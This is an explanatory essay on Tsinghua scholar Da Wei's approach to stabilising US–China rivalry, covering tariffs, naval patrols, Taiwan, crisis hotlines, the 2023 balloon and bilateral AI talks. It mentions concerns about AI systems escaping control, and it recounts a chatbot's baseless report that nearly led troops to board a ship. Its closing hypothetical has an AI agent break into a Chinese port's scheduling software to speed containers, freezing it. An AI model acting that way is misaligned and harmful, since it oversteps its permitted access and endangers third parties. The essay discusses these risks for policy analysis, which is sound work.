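# Da Wei on managing US–China rivalry and the risks of artificial intelligence

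## Who is Da Wei, and why does he think the rivalry can be stable?

Da Wei is a Chinese scholar of international relations who specialises in the United States. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and directs its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). His central argument is that China and the United States can keep a long rivalry stable without settling it. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the two countries can do without friendship so long as they avoid becoming enemies.

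Da worked in state think tanks before he came to Tsinghua. When he wrote *Sino-U.S. Relations* (2017), an article dating from 2015, he headed the American studies institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing. His CISS colleague Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, joined him on *A Beijing Moment* (2026), a CISS podcast about that year's Beijing summit.

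Scholars in his position often meet Americans through track-two dialogue, organised talks in which scholars and former officials can test ideas without binding their governments. In 2015 Da wanted the two countries to use such talks to go through short lists of each other's worst grievances and separate misunderstandings from real conflicts. Governments can still interfere with talks among experts. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist recalls that the George W. Bush administration asked one long-running conference in California to drop strategic stability from its agenda.

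The events behind Da's argument begin in late 2017, when the first Trump administration started to call its China policy "strategic competition". Beijing long refused to describe the relationship that way. A trade war broke out in 2018, and Joe Biden later kept the policy of strategic competition and drew allies into it. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, tried to steady relations in Bali in November 2022. A Chinese high-altitude balloon then flew into American airspace, and the two leaders did not signal stability again until they met in San Francisco in November 2023.

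Trump's return brought two rounds of trade escalation in 2025 before he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Each government shelved a measure for one year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Washington held back its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China held back new controls on rare earths, metals that many American industries need for magnets. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 and accepted Xi's formula for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". Xi came to Washington on 24 September. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the Washington meeting produced new mechanisms on trade and investment and an official dialogue on artificial intelligence, but left Taiwan and technology competition, among other issues, unresolved.

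### How far he speaks for Beijing

Foreign readers often study Da's essays for clues to what the Chinese leadership thinks. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the CIA's former head of China analysis suggested Beijing had probably approved the essay Da published in *Foreign Affairs* that September. This is one experienced analyst's guess, and the short report gives no evidence of approval.

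There are other signs that he is close to official thinking. Xi proposed the new formula on 14 May 2026. CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) announced on 22 May that Da and a doctoral student, Zhou Wuhua, had a 23-page article about it in the May issue of that journal, a leading one in China. A research group at his old institute had already called for a "strategic, constructive, and stable" relationship in CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), dated 13 May. Some establishment scholars probably knew the vocabulary before the public did, or had helped to circulate it. That would show that they had access to official thinking, but not that they were speaking on instruction.

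Da also has views of his own. *How China Should Engage with the US and the World*, an issue of the Sinification newsletter on Chinese policy debates, presents him as a moderate among hawkish voices and notes that even the nationalist *Global Times* ran his early 2023 article. He states China's aims in the Communist Party's terms and quotes Xi with approval, but uses that language to warn Chinese readers against seeing threats everywhere. His texts are good evidence of what a well-placed moderate can say in public, but much poorer evidence of what the leadership has decided.

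### Four beliefs and an uncomfortable coexistence

Da made his main argument in December 2023, in an essay for the Shanghai news outlet *The Paper* that appeared in English as *Dynamics and Lessons of the "New Normal" in Sino-U.S. Relations*. He thought relations had stopped getting worse because people in both countries were coming to share four beliefs.

One was that the relationship would stay mostly negative for a long time. For decades after 1972, when the two governments ended their estrangement, cooperation had outweighed competition. In the five years before he wrote, the balance had reversed. Some people welcomed the change and others resented it, but both sides were learning to treat it as structural and face it fairly calmly.

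Both sides had also become convinced that neither wanted a showdown. They had already been hurt by partial decoupling, the unwinding of ties in trade, technology and society, and mainstream opinion in each country held that a complete break would do far more harm than good. War would benefit no one. The leaders signalled stability in Bali, then did so again in San Francisco after the balloon crisis. Da argued that such a signal is more credible when leaders repeat it after a setback.

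Both countries had also run into the limits of their power. China could not stop the Netherlands from joining American restrictions on chips, or the American alliances with Japan and South Korea from growing closer together. The United States could not make most countries choose a side or force supply chains out of China. If both governments chose sensible policies, neither was likely to win quickly.

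The last belief was about resilience. Americans had been anxious about China's rise, but then found their economy in good shape and their companies ahead in generative AI. Chinese people had come out of the pandemic under American pressure and still expected years of growth. Da even saw some benefit in the American restrictions, which opened the home market to Chinese firms and pushed them to do their own research.

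Together, these beliefs remove most of the reasons to risk a confrontation. A government that expects no quick victory has little to gain from a showdown, and if it also thinks it can prosper under pressure, it has no need to strike before its position weakens. Da called the result an "uncomfortable coexistence" that neither side likes, though neither has a better option. The official contacts that resumed around the San Francisco summit also gave it an institutional basis.

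Da's argument is weakest in its evidence about what people believed. He infers their beliefs from events and from his own conversations with officials and scholars, but a government can behave calmly for other reasons, such as an approaching election. Da himself said it was hard to tell whether the new normal would last, and warned that a sudden crisis or a run of hostile exchanges could end it.

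In the same essay, Da considers how much alarm a rivalry deserves. Security scholars call treating an issue as a matter of national security "securitization", and they hold that it depends on judgment as well as on the facts. Da compares it to flood control, where experts have to decide how high a river may rise before they sound the alarm. If they set the warning level too high, nobody will be prepared when the flood comes, but if they set it too low, people will respond to every small rise and use up resources they will need later.

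He thought China in particular should worry about setting the level too low. On several visits to the United States in 2023, he noticed that the rivalry absorbed Washington but left most other Americans fairly indifferent, whereas it reached much further into Chinese life. He attributed this to the difference in strength, since the stronger country has resources to spare. A weaker country that puts security ahead of everything else, he argued, loses the social vitality and innovation it needs for a long contest. It also starts to judge every third country by its stance on the United States. In his reading of the twentieth century, rivals seldom defeated a great power outright, and the greater danger was the harm it did to itself in response to outside pressure.

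The river analogy is useful, but it leaves out how a rival reacts to where the warning mark is set, which matters for stability. When one government reclassifies a technology or a company as a security matter, the other tends to respond in kind, and the danger grows.

### From denying competition to managing it

Da was writing about stability well before 2023. In his 2015 article he pictured US–China relations as a pendulum on a line that runs from enemy through "New Cold War" to partnership and alliance. By New Cold War he meant serious confrontation over strategy and politics while trade and cultural ties stay roughly normal. He wanted the two countries to build "macro strategic stability", shared understandings and institutions that would keep the pendulum between New Cold War and a point just short of partnership. He warned that they might have little time to build it, because nobody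 could tell where American politics would go after 2017.

The relationship he accepted in 2023 was arguably already out of bounds on that scale, since the conflict had spread to trade and technology. He now had the more modest aim of explaining how to live in a mostly hostile relationship, which he had once hoped to prevent.

In 2023 Da Wei still defended Beijing's refusal to call the relationship a strategic competition. He reasoned that a competitor measures itself against someone else. In his view, this described US policy, which aimed to widen America's lead over China. China wanted to raise its own income per head from nearly $12,000 to $20,000 or $30,000, and whether the gap with America grew or shrank mattered less. He granted that the two countries competed in particular fields such as AI, chips and aircraft engines. The distinction is coherent, but it rests on motives, which outsiders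 cannot easily check. A subsidy for advanced chips looks much the same to Washington whether China wants to overtake America or make its own people richer.

Before the 2024 American election, Da feared that even an uncomfortable stability might not survive. The Carter Center's *Da Wei on the U.S. Election and U.S.-China Relations* summarises an interview in which he said that relations could go into "freefall" if a re-elected Trump carried out even a few of the policies then under discussion, such as high tariffs. Trump won and imposed high tariffs, but the decline in relations did not last. By September 2025, Da thought that stability was possible but real improvement very difficult, as he said in China-US Focus' *Stability Without Improvement*.

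His *Foreign Affairs* essay the next month was more hopeful. He now saw a chance for a "normal" relationship, cool but not hostile, in which the two countries would keep competing and both governments would regulate the intensity. He thought American policy no longer had a single target, because Trump had turned against the whole system of globalisation and was pressing allies as well as China. He also thought that both countries had become openly nationalist, and that their projects of national renewal could coexist if neither obstructed the other. He included proposals on Taiwan, military patrols and investment, but admitted that such a change was "far from guaranteed". The difference from his 2023 essay may partly reflect the audience, since he wrote the earlier one for Chinese readers, to lower their sense of threat, and this one for Americans on the day of a summit.

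Official language moved in the same direction. In 2023 Xi told the American secretary of state that great-power competition was out of step with the times. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists the four parts of his new formula: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences, and a peace that both sides can expect to last. In Pekingnology's *Beijing's new language*, the researcher Jia Min also sees China bringing competition into its vocabulary more openly. According to Semafor's summary of Da's September 2026 essay, Da himself says that Beijing once rejected the American framing and has become more confident about managing the competition.

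Da considers Washington's agreement very important. On a podcast cited by Rust (2026) in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, he called it the first time the United States had accepted a Chinese concept for the relationship. But in a 2015 article he wrote that the Obama administration had once accepted Xi's earlier phrase, a "new type of major country relationship", and then cooled towards it, partly because nobody had worked out what it meant in practice. In September 2026 he said more cautiously that it was "the first time in more than a decade". The precedent is not encouraging, and Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, already finds that the two governments mean different things by the new phrase.

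In their article, Da and Zhou Wuhua place the formula in an age of "dual-core multipolarity". The term suggests a world of many powers in which two far outweigh the rest. Da described a similar world in 2015, with China and the United States in a first group of their own and a widening gap between them and the other powers.

### Why it does not mean nuclear détente

In his September essay, *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026), Da uses "strategic stability" to describe "a new equilibrium" in which the two countries stop relations from getting worse and cooperate where their interests allow. He says the phrase "does not refer to nuclear détente." In arms control, the term has long meant a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to arm, because each could still retaliate after an attack.

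This broader use has a history in China. The Brookings essay describes a holistic school, which treats nuclear weapons as one of many factors in the stability between states, and a narrower school, which keeps to the arms control meaning. The holistic view has more influence among Chinese diplomats and scholars of international relations. Da's 2015 article fits this view well, since stability in nuclear weapons, cyberspace and outer space was one of three parts of his framework, alongside trust over core interests and joint leadership of international institutions. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) likewise reads the 2026 formula as covering politics and economics as much as the military balance.

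The distinction between the two meanings matters in practice because the two presidents could announce a political equilibrium without resolving their countries' nuclear dispute. Nuclear stability in the strict sense would require Washington to accept that it cannot fully prevent Chinese retaliation. China has long asked for this, but the United States has not agreed, and it is planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system that Chinese experts regard as a rejection of the principle.

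The wider meaning is much harder to test. An analyst can estimate how many Chinese missiles would survive a first strike, but no similar calculation shows whether a political equilibrium exists. Both governments can keep declaring one while changing their conduct very little. Da himself expected no change in technology competition after the Beijing summit, according to Caixin Global's *US-China summit signals shift from pure competition, experts say* (2026).

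### Does knowing the cost make the calm last?

Da infers that both sides will keep the rivalry within bounds because they know conflict would be ruinous. The record since 2023 gives this some support. Relations recovered after the balloon incident, the tariffs of spring 2025 and the export controls of that October. Da reads these recoveries as a sign that both economies have a structural need for steady relations.

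The spring of 2025 also shows how the mechanism can fail. In 2023 Da had said that both countries were learning the limits of their power. Yet he told China-US Focus that Trump began his second term believing high tariffs alone would make other countries yield, including China. Trump changed his approach after China retaliated. The US government had to relearn those limits through the kind of clash that knowing them was supposed to prevent, because a new government may not share its predecessor's beliefs.

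All three recoveries followed disputes in which nobody had died and which leaders could end by decisions such as lowering a tariff or postponing an export rule. A collision between warships would leave them less time and less control. In his 2015 article, Da wrote that the crises of 1996 (over Taiwan), 1999 (the American bombing of China's embassy in Yugoslavia) and 2001 (the Hainan Island incident) were more tense than anything in 2014 but less serious, because neither country then doubted the other's overall intentions as much. If he is right, an accident today would be harder to contain than the same accident was in 2001, however well both governments understood how destructive a war would be.

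The damage each country would suffer from a confrontation can also change. Semafor described the calm after the Beijing summit as delicate, with Trump in a hurry to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths. *Donald Trump's Visit to China*, an analysis from the Polish institute PISM, concludes that both countries want time to reduce their dependence on each other. If mutual dependence restrains them, each is using the calm to weaken that restraint. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, adds that China has remained wary despite Trump's friendlier gestures.

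In a March 2026 interview, translated in Pekingnology's *China does not want America's job* (2026), Da said that stability has to rest on the strength of both countries, especially China's, rather than on American goodwill or luck. In his view, the United States will accept coexistence once it is convinced that it cannot gain overwhelming superiority. This is a more reliable basis for stability than a shared belief about costs, because it would survive a change of president. But China has to build that strength in the technologies where Washington is trying to keep its lead, and Americans may respond by competing harder.

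The damage that confrontation causes gives leaders a reason to back down, and it probably explains why relations have recovered each time. But leaders may still not know what happened in the first hours of an incident, and a new president may not believe what the last one learned. Da raised the second problem in 2015, when he called it dangerous for relations to drift downwards unless leaders kept pulling them back. He wanted an "autopilot" to replace this constant steering. In the 2026 interview he described an era in which "leadership is key" and judged Trump's view of China to be relatively favourable, so the calm still depends heavily on the two leaders. He added that China hopes for more institutional arrangements in trade and between the two militaries.

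## What does he propose to keep a dispute from becoming a crisis?

Most of Da's proposals are meant to remove the causes of disputes between China and the United States. He says much less about what officials should do in the first hours of an incident. His fullest list of proposals is in *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship*, the essay he published on the day of the Busan truce. He discusses hotlines and military contacts mainly in interviews.

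### Limits on the economic contest

Da wants both governments to regulate the intensity of their competition, but he does not name a ceiling for tariffs or export controls, or a body to enforce one. He is more specific in proposing a clearer line between the parts of the two economies that should stay connected and the parts each country should keep to itself.

He explained this idea in November 2023 on a CISS podcast, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Da Wei on China-U.S. Relations following Xi-Biden meeting in San Francisco*. American officials were then describing their technology restrictions as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning a few technologies under strict protection. Da agreed that every country needs such a yard, but he complained that the American one had grown too big and that its fence kept moving, so businesses felt insecure even where trade was still legal. Under his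 proposal, Washington would shrink the yard and hold the fence still so that companies in both countries could plan. Where distrust was understandable, he wanted the governments to discuss it first, then set aside whatever they could not resolve and work together elsewhere.

Da would accept a fairly poor deal for the sake of predictability. In an August 2025 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, he said that China had almost no chance of getting tariffs as low as Europe's or Japan's, but that a deal at a higher rate would still help. François Godement, in *Negotiating Stability*, found few other concessions in the interview. Da also thought Washington might cut the part of the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, if the two countries cooperated better against the drug. That part made up two-thirds of the 30 per cent tariff he was discussing. The two countries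 had made a similar exchange in 2023, when the United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute and China agreed to cooperate with Washington on fentanyl.

He also wants the two economies to depend on each other more equally. For decades China relied on American finance and advanced technology, while Americans relied on cheap Chinese goods, and Da thinks neither country will accept that arrangement any longer. He proposes allowing large Chinese investments in electric vehicles and batteries in the United States, limited to sectors that both governments approve. Americans would get factories and technology, and Chinese firms would get a lasting place in the American market. He expects both sides to protect the new arrangement because they would feel they were benefiting from it.

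By April 2026 he was describing a harsher balance that already existed. In a Peking University lecture, reported in Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations* (2026), he called it "mutual assured disruption", a term he adapted from nuclear deterrence. The United States can disrupt China's supply of technology, and in 2025 China showed that it could do similar damage by withholding rare earths, so neither can safely apply maximum pressure. Da called this balance far from ideal, and it will weaken as the two countries reduce their dependence on each other. Investment might restrain them for longer, but factories take years to build and need political permission. American officials could also easily put electric cars on the forbidden side of the line Da wants to draw, because the cars carry cameras and a network connection.

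It is still unclear where that line should run. In Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says* (2026), an interview from November, Da said that much of the decoupling that was going to happen had already happened, and that the ties that had survived eight years of pressure would probably last. If so, the two governments could start from the separation that already exists. But asked about supply chains in general, he said he did not know whether the right balance was 70 per cent development and 30 per cent security, or something else.

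### Patrols near China's coast

Da distinguishes between several kinds of American military activity near China. In freedom-of-navigation operations, the US Navy sails through waters to challenge maritime claims it considers excessive, such as China's rule that foreign warships need approval to enter its territorial sea. American warships also pass through the Taiwan Strait, and American aircraft collect intelligence close to Chinese airspace. In 2001, one of those aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, and the Chinese pilot died.

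In the 2023 interview Da granted that the United States has a legal right to sail through the strait, most of which he described as high seas. He called the legality of the other two activities debatable. His main objection was political, that the Americans were sending a message. He said the Chinese ships and aircraft that went out to meet them were acting legally too. In his 2025 essay he proposed that the United States carry out fewer of these operations and gather more intelligence by satellite. This would reduce the risk of a clash, and he argued that the United States could still keep its commitments to its allies. He does not say what China would do in return, although the danger of a collision also depends on how closely Chinese pilots fly.

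Satellites could replace only part of what the patrols do. They can photograph a naval base, but they cannot contest a maritime claim, and Da explained in 2023 that Americans fear staying away would look like accepting the claim. Satellites also have limits in gathering intelligence: Gupta (2023), in *US-China Effort to Set "Guardrails" Fizzles with Balloon Incident*, notes that both countries have programmes for high-altitude balloons, which can stay over one place for long periods and do some things that satellites cannot. Da's request for fewer operations is more practical, since a navy can challenge a claim once a year instead of every few months without conceding it.

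### An exchange on Taiwan

On Taiwan, Da proposes that Washington formally oppose independence, which goes further than its usual position of not supporting it. He also proposes that Beijing hold fewer military exercises and increase contacts across the strait. He reasons that Chinese leaders who still see hope of peaceful reunification will feel less urgency about using force.

He had been looking for a bargain of this sort since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. That month, in *How Can We Achieve New Stability on the Taiwan Issue*, he called for a new "strategic understanding" between the US and Chinese governments. He thought a return to the status quo of ten years earlier was unrealistic. When relations were good, each government had held back over Taiwan to protect them, but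 now neither had much reason to. China had also grown stronger relative to both the United States and Taiwan, which worried Americans and made the Chinese public less patient.

His model was the period from 1972 to 1979, when the two governments worked out a formula on Taiwan to suit new strategic conditions. Some scholars wanted to add a fourth joint communiqué to the three that already govern the relationship. Da thought this was unrealistic but agreed with the purpose, which was for each side to restrain itself and reassure the other. The two great difficulties he saw were that leaders would have to resist hostile opinion at home and that each government would have to signal restraint in a way the other could read correctly.

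In the same essay, Da explained how such understandings wear away. He thought each side defends a "red zone" over Taiwan rather than a red line, with blurred edges that the other side can keep stepping over. He compared the American One China policy, which keeps Washington's ties with Taiwan unofficial, to a temple. The Americans had carried out the Buddha statues one by one, he wrote, and still insisted that the temple was there. He acknowledged that Americans are similarly suspicious of China, which keeps promising peaceful reunification while its forces grow and operate more widely.

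His 2025 exchange could erode in the same way. A president could declare opposition to independence and keep expanding arms sales, and Beijing could cut its exercises one year and resume them the next. More contact across the strait would also need cooperation from Taiwan's government, but Da gives it no part in the bargain. He does not seem to have expected much himself. Six weeks before the essay appeared, he said in China-US Focus' *Interview with Da Wei* (2025) that Trump was unlikely to oppose independence explicitly and would more likely restate existing policy.

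### Hotlines and regular meetings

American officials often use the word "guardrails" for agreed limits, rules and contacts that stop competition from turning into conflict. Da has reservations about the idea but supports most of the contacts. In 2023 he described how these contacts might develop. The two leaders could telephone each other in a crisis. American officers responsible for maritime security could meet regularly with the heads of China's regional commands, so that each side at least knew how the other saw the South China Sea. Later the two militaries might agree on rules for avoiding collisions and for containing the consequences if one happened. The San Francisco summit restored military dialogue but produced none of these rules.

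By August 2025 he also wanted regular meetings between the two countries' officials in charge of economics, foreign policy and the armed forces, because "we cannot just rely on the two presidents". At a Beijing security conference that September, according to China-US Focus, he said neither government had a strong incentive to improve relations, but both were focused on managing risk. He suggested that Trump and Xi could agree to more frequent high-level dialogue.

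The governments have since built some of this. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced new military channels in November 2025 after meeting his Chinese counterpart. The policy institute CIRSD reports that the Beijing summit of May 2026 created a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and a working group on AI. The trade board had the clearest task, to keep tariffs as low as possible and prepare results for the September summit.

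Da says little about the hotline itself. In 2023 he mentioned it as one contact among several, but he didn't say how soon someone should answer or what the caller should do if nobody did, a problem American officials had faced that February.

### The balloon

On 1 February 2023 people in Billings, Montana, saw a large balloon overhead. The next day the Pentagon identified it as a Chinese surveillance balloon. Chinese officials privately expressed regret, but on 3 February the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing hours before his flight. China's foreign ministry said on 4 February that a civilian research airship had blown off course. That was partly plausible, since an American official later appeared to confirm that the balloon had strayed, but its planned route would have taken it over Hawaii and Guam, where the United States has major bases. An American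 fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, tried to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a telephone link that the two governments had agreed in 2008, but Wei refused the call. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) quotes his ministry's explanation that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Diplomats had more success, and Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, in Munich on 18 February. But by the end of April Blinken had still not gone to Beijing, and Biden had not made the call to Xi that he had promised.

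For Da, the important fact is that the two presidents met in San Francisco that November and committed themselves to stability again. In his 2026 lecture he counted the balloon as the third of five shocks since 2018, after the first tariff war and the collapse in relations during the pandemic, and before the two trade escalations of 2025. He said relations returned to stability after every shock, whichever party held the White House, which is why he calls the need for stability structural. But in December 2023 he wrote that relations had "finally" stabilised between the Bali and San Francisco meetings, which suggests that the first two shocks led to years of decline and support his argument less well than the last three.

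The recovery from the balloon also took nine months. It is good evidence that both governments wanted to repair relations, but little evidence of whether they could manage an emergency. The balloon moved slowly, so officials had days to decide what to do. The Chinese had expressed regret before the Americans fired, and Blinken had stayed home anyway, so a lack of information was not the main problem either. Sun, a colleague of Da's at CISS, blamed American domestic politics. He told the Global Times that some departments had tried to use the incident for their China strategy and then lost control of it, and that the Biden administration may have been overconfident about guardrails. CFR's *What China's Surveillance Balloon Says About U.S.-China Relations* (2023) concluded, more bleakly, that neither country was prepared for a serious crisis.

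Freeman and McFarland, two American specialists on China, regard Wei's refusal as normal Chinese behaviour. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 the foreign ministry waited twelve hours before answering the American ambassador about the collision near Hainan. Austin and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, could not reach their counterparts during Pelosi's visit in 2022. Chinese officials will negotiate new channels after a crisis, to repair relations, but seldom use them during one. One reason is that nobody below the top wants to speak to foreigners until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage.

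If they are right, the regular meetings Da wants would help before and after an incident but do little during one. They give only one clear counterexample. In the autumn of 2020, Milley used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not planning to provoke a military crisis before the election. Chinese leaders took that call when they thought an American attack might be close. This suggests they may answer when they badly need to know what Washington intends, which is also when silence would be most dangerous, but a single case is not much for a commander to rely on.

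### Do guardrails encourage the danger?

One Chinese argument for being slow to answer is that an American navy that trusts a hotline to contain accidents may patrol closer to China, just as a driver with a seatbelt may drive faster. Da's colleague Zhou Bo, in an essay titled *Adding "Guardrails" Must Respect Each Other's Core Interests*, compared Washington to someone who keeps throwing wood into a stove and expects the water never to boil. He wrote that the Americans and the Soviets had separate spheres of influence in the Cold War, whereas American forces now operate close to China with no buffer. He concluded that the Americans wanted guardrails at the expense of China's security and territorial integrity. China Daily's *'Guardrails' mustn't be at cost of Chinese security* (2023), an editorial published in the weeks after the balloon incident, made the same complaint in its headline.

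Da shares much of this view. In the 2023 interview he called it "reasonable" to argue that talk of guardrails could mean the Americans want to go on infringing on China's interests "safely". He said that only an end to the provocations would answer this argument, and he did not expect one. But he supported military dialogue because he did not want a minor accident to start a war or kill soldiers. Other Chinese specialists put more weight on crisis management. Zhang Tuosheng (2020) argued that it is the first task in China's security relations with the United States and Japan, and warned that a badly managed military crisis would push China and the United States into full confrontation.

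The history does not support the strongest form of the seatbelt argument. By Da's account, the US Navy began its freedom-of-navigation operations around 1979 and the two governments set up their first crisis line only in 1998, so the Americans were willing to patrol without one. The argument makes more sense as a bargaining position. Beijing wants the patrols to stop, and the risk of an accident is one of the few things that discourage Washington from running them. If Chinese officers always answered the phone, that risk would fall. Da is willing to give up some of this leverage to protect the crews, and he separately asks for fewer patrols. China could commit to answering in return for fewer American patrols, but Da does not link the two in his 2025 essay.

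## What does his approach imply for AI?

Da has written far more about tariffs, Taiwan and naval patrols than about artificial intelligence. His December 2023 essay mentions AI twice, once as evidence of American resilience and once in a list with chips and aircraft engines. He calls the importance of competing in such technologies "self-evident", but also points out that 600 million Chinese people had incomes of only about 1,000 yuan a month, and says that advanced technology is no reason to play down "the happiness of a full plate and glass". At the Beijing security conference in September 2025, he named technological advances and Trump's policies as sources of uncertainty between the major powers, but the China-US Focus summary of his remarks does not mention AI.

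These remarks are too brief to count as a policy on AI, and his colleagues offer more detailed proposals, but his general argument still applies. If AI is one of several industries in which the two countries compete, neither has to treat the other's latest model as a national defeat. His warning against securitization would also apply to a government that sees a threat in every foreign AI product.

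### The work of his centre

CISS began discussing AI with Americans well before the two governments did. Since October 2019 it has run a track-two dialogue on AI and international security with Brookings, a think tank in Washington. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an essay collection CISS published that month. Each side has also published three reports on terminology, so that Chinese and American experts understand each other's terms.

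The collection has five essays, none by Da, on safety, official cooperation, artificial general intelligence, military uses and disinformation. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, describes track-two talks that range from AI systems escaping human control to AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the same cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

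Xiao worries most that governments will mistake technical failures for hostile acts. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that doubt could be dangerous in a crisis. Like Da, she warns against excessive securitization. If both governments see every advance in AI as a gain for one and a loss for the other, she argues, cooperation on safety will become politically difficult when they need it most.

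Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, is cautious about military AI and would rather build on principles the two governments already share than rush into substantive military talks. The two governments could ask Britain, France and Russia to promise, as China and the United States have, to keep nuclear weapons under human control, or they could extend the promise to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he proposes that experts go through the steps of deploying nuclear weapons and deciding to use them, to find where AI would be too dangerous. He sees more room for cooperation in civilian matters, and he hopes the two countries can come to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

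By September 2026, Xiao had proposed more practical measures in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026): emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, a joint technical working group, and ways for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents and of flaws in AI systems. She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. She also criticised Beijing for having no clear public agenda, which let Americans choose most of the topics. Her proposals cover the first hours after something has gone wrong, the part of a crisis that Da discusses least.

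### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed its risks and how to govern it globally. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. After the Busan meeting in 2025, the two governments said only that they would continue to cooperate on AI. Xiao pointed out in September 2026 that they had gone more than two years without another official conversation on the subject, so Sun's claim that Geneva made AI a standing item in official dialogue was optimistic.

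Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new intergovernmental dialogue. Talks on AI followed on 20 September in New York, when China's vice-premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to meet again in Shenzhen in November, set up an emergency line, and reach a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents, which are AI programs that act on their own and escape control.

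A few days later, both governments announced the results of Xi's visit to Washington, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas China wrote "AI" and "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

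A foreign reporter then asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had adopted the American approach of focusing on safety and warnings between particular parties. China had previously preferred broad multilateral governance. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

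The incident channel was still a plan in November. In a speech on the 10th, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the governments had agreed to establish it and that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

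Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for joint work on its risks (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The AsiaOne report doesn't mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the channel. On 24 November a Caixin essay by Gilad Abiri still described the next session as set for that month. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

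The Shenzhen agreement goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke of "major" military operations and of a human being "involved", and both words are vague. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report about an American near-miss that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops gathered to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. If this account is right, humans were involved at every stage and still came close to boarding the ship, until one person with the expertise and authority to check the chatbot's report prevented it.

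Huxiu's commentator links this story to the incident channel because CNN published it two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection, and the two had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

### A hypothetical port

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Da or his colleagues. An American logistics company tells an AI agent to get its clients' containers through a Chinese port faster. The agent gets into the port's scheduling software and starts to change the order of the cranes' work. The system locks up, and ships begin to queue offshore. Within hours, Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States, but they cannot tell whether a company has lost control of its software, a criminal has hijacked it, or the American military is rehearsing an attack.

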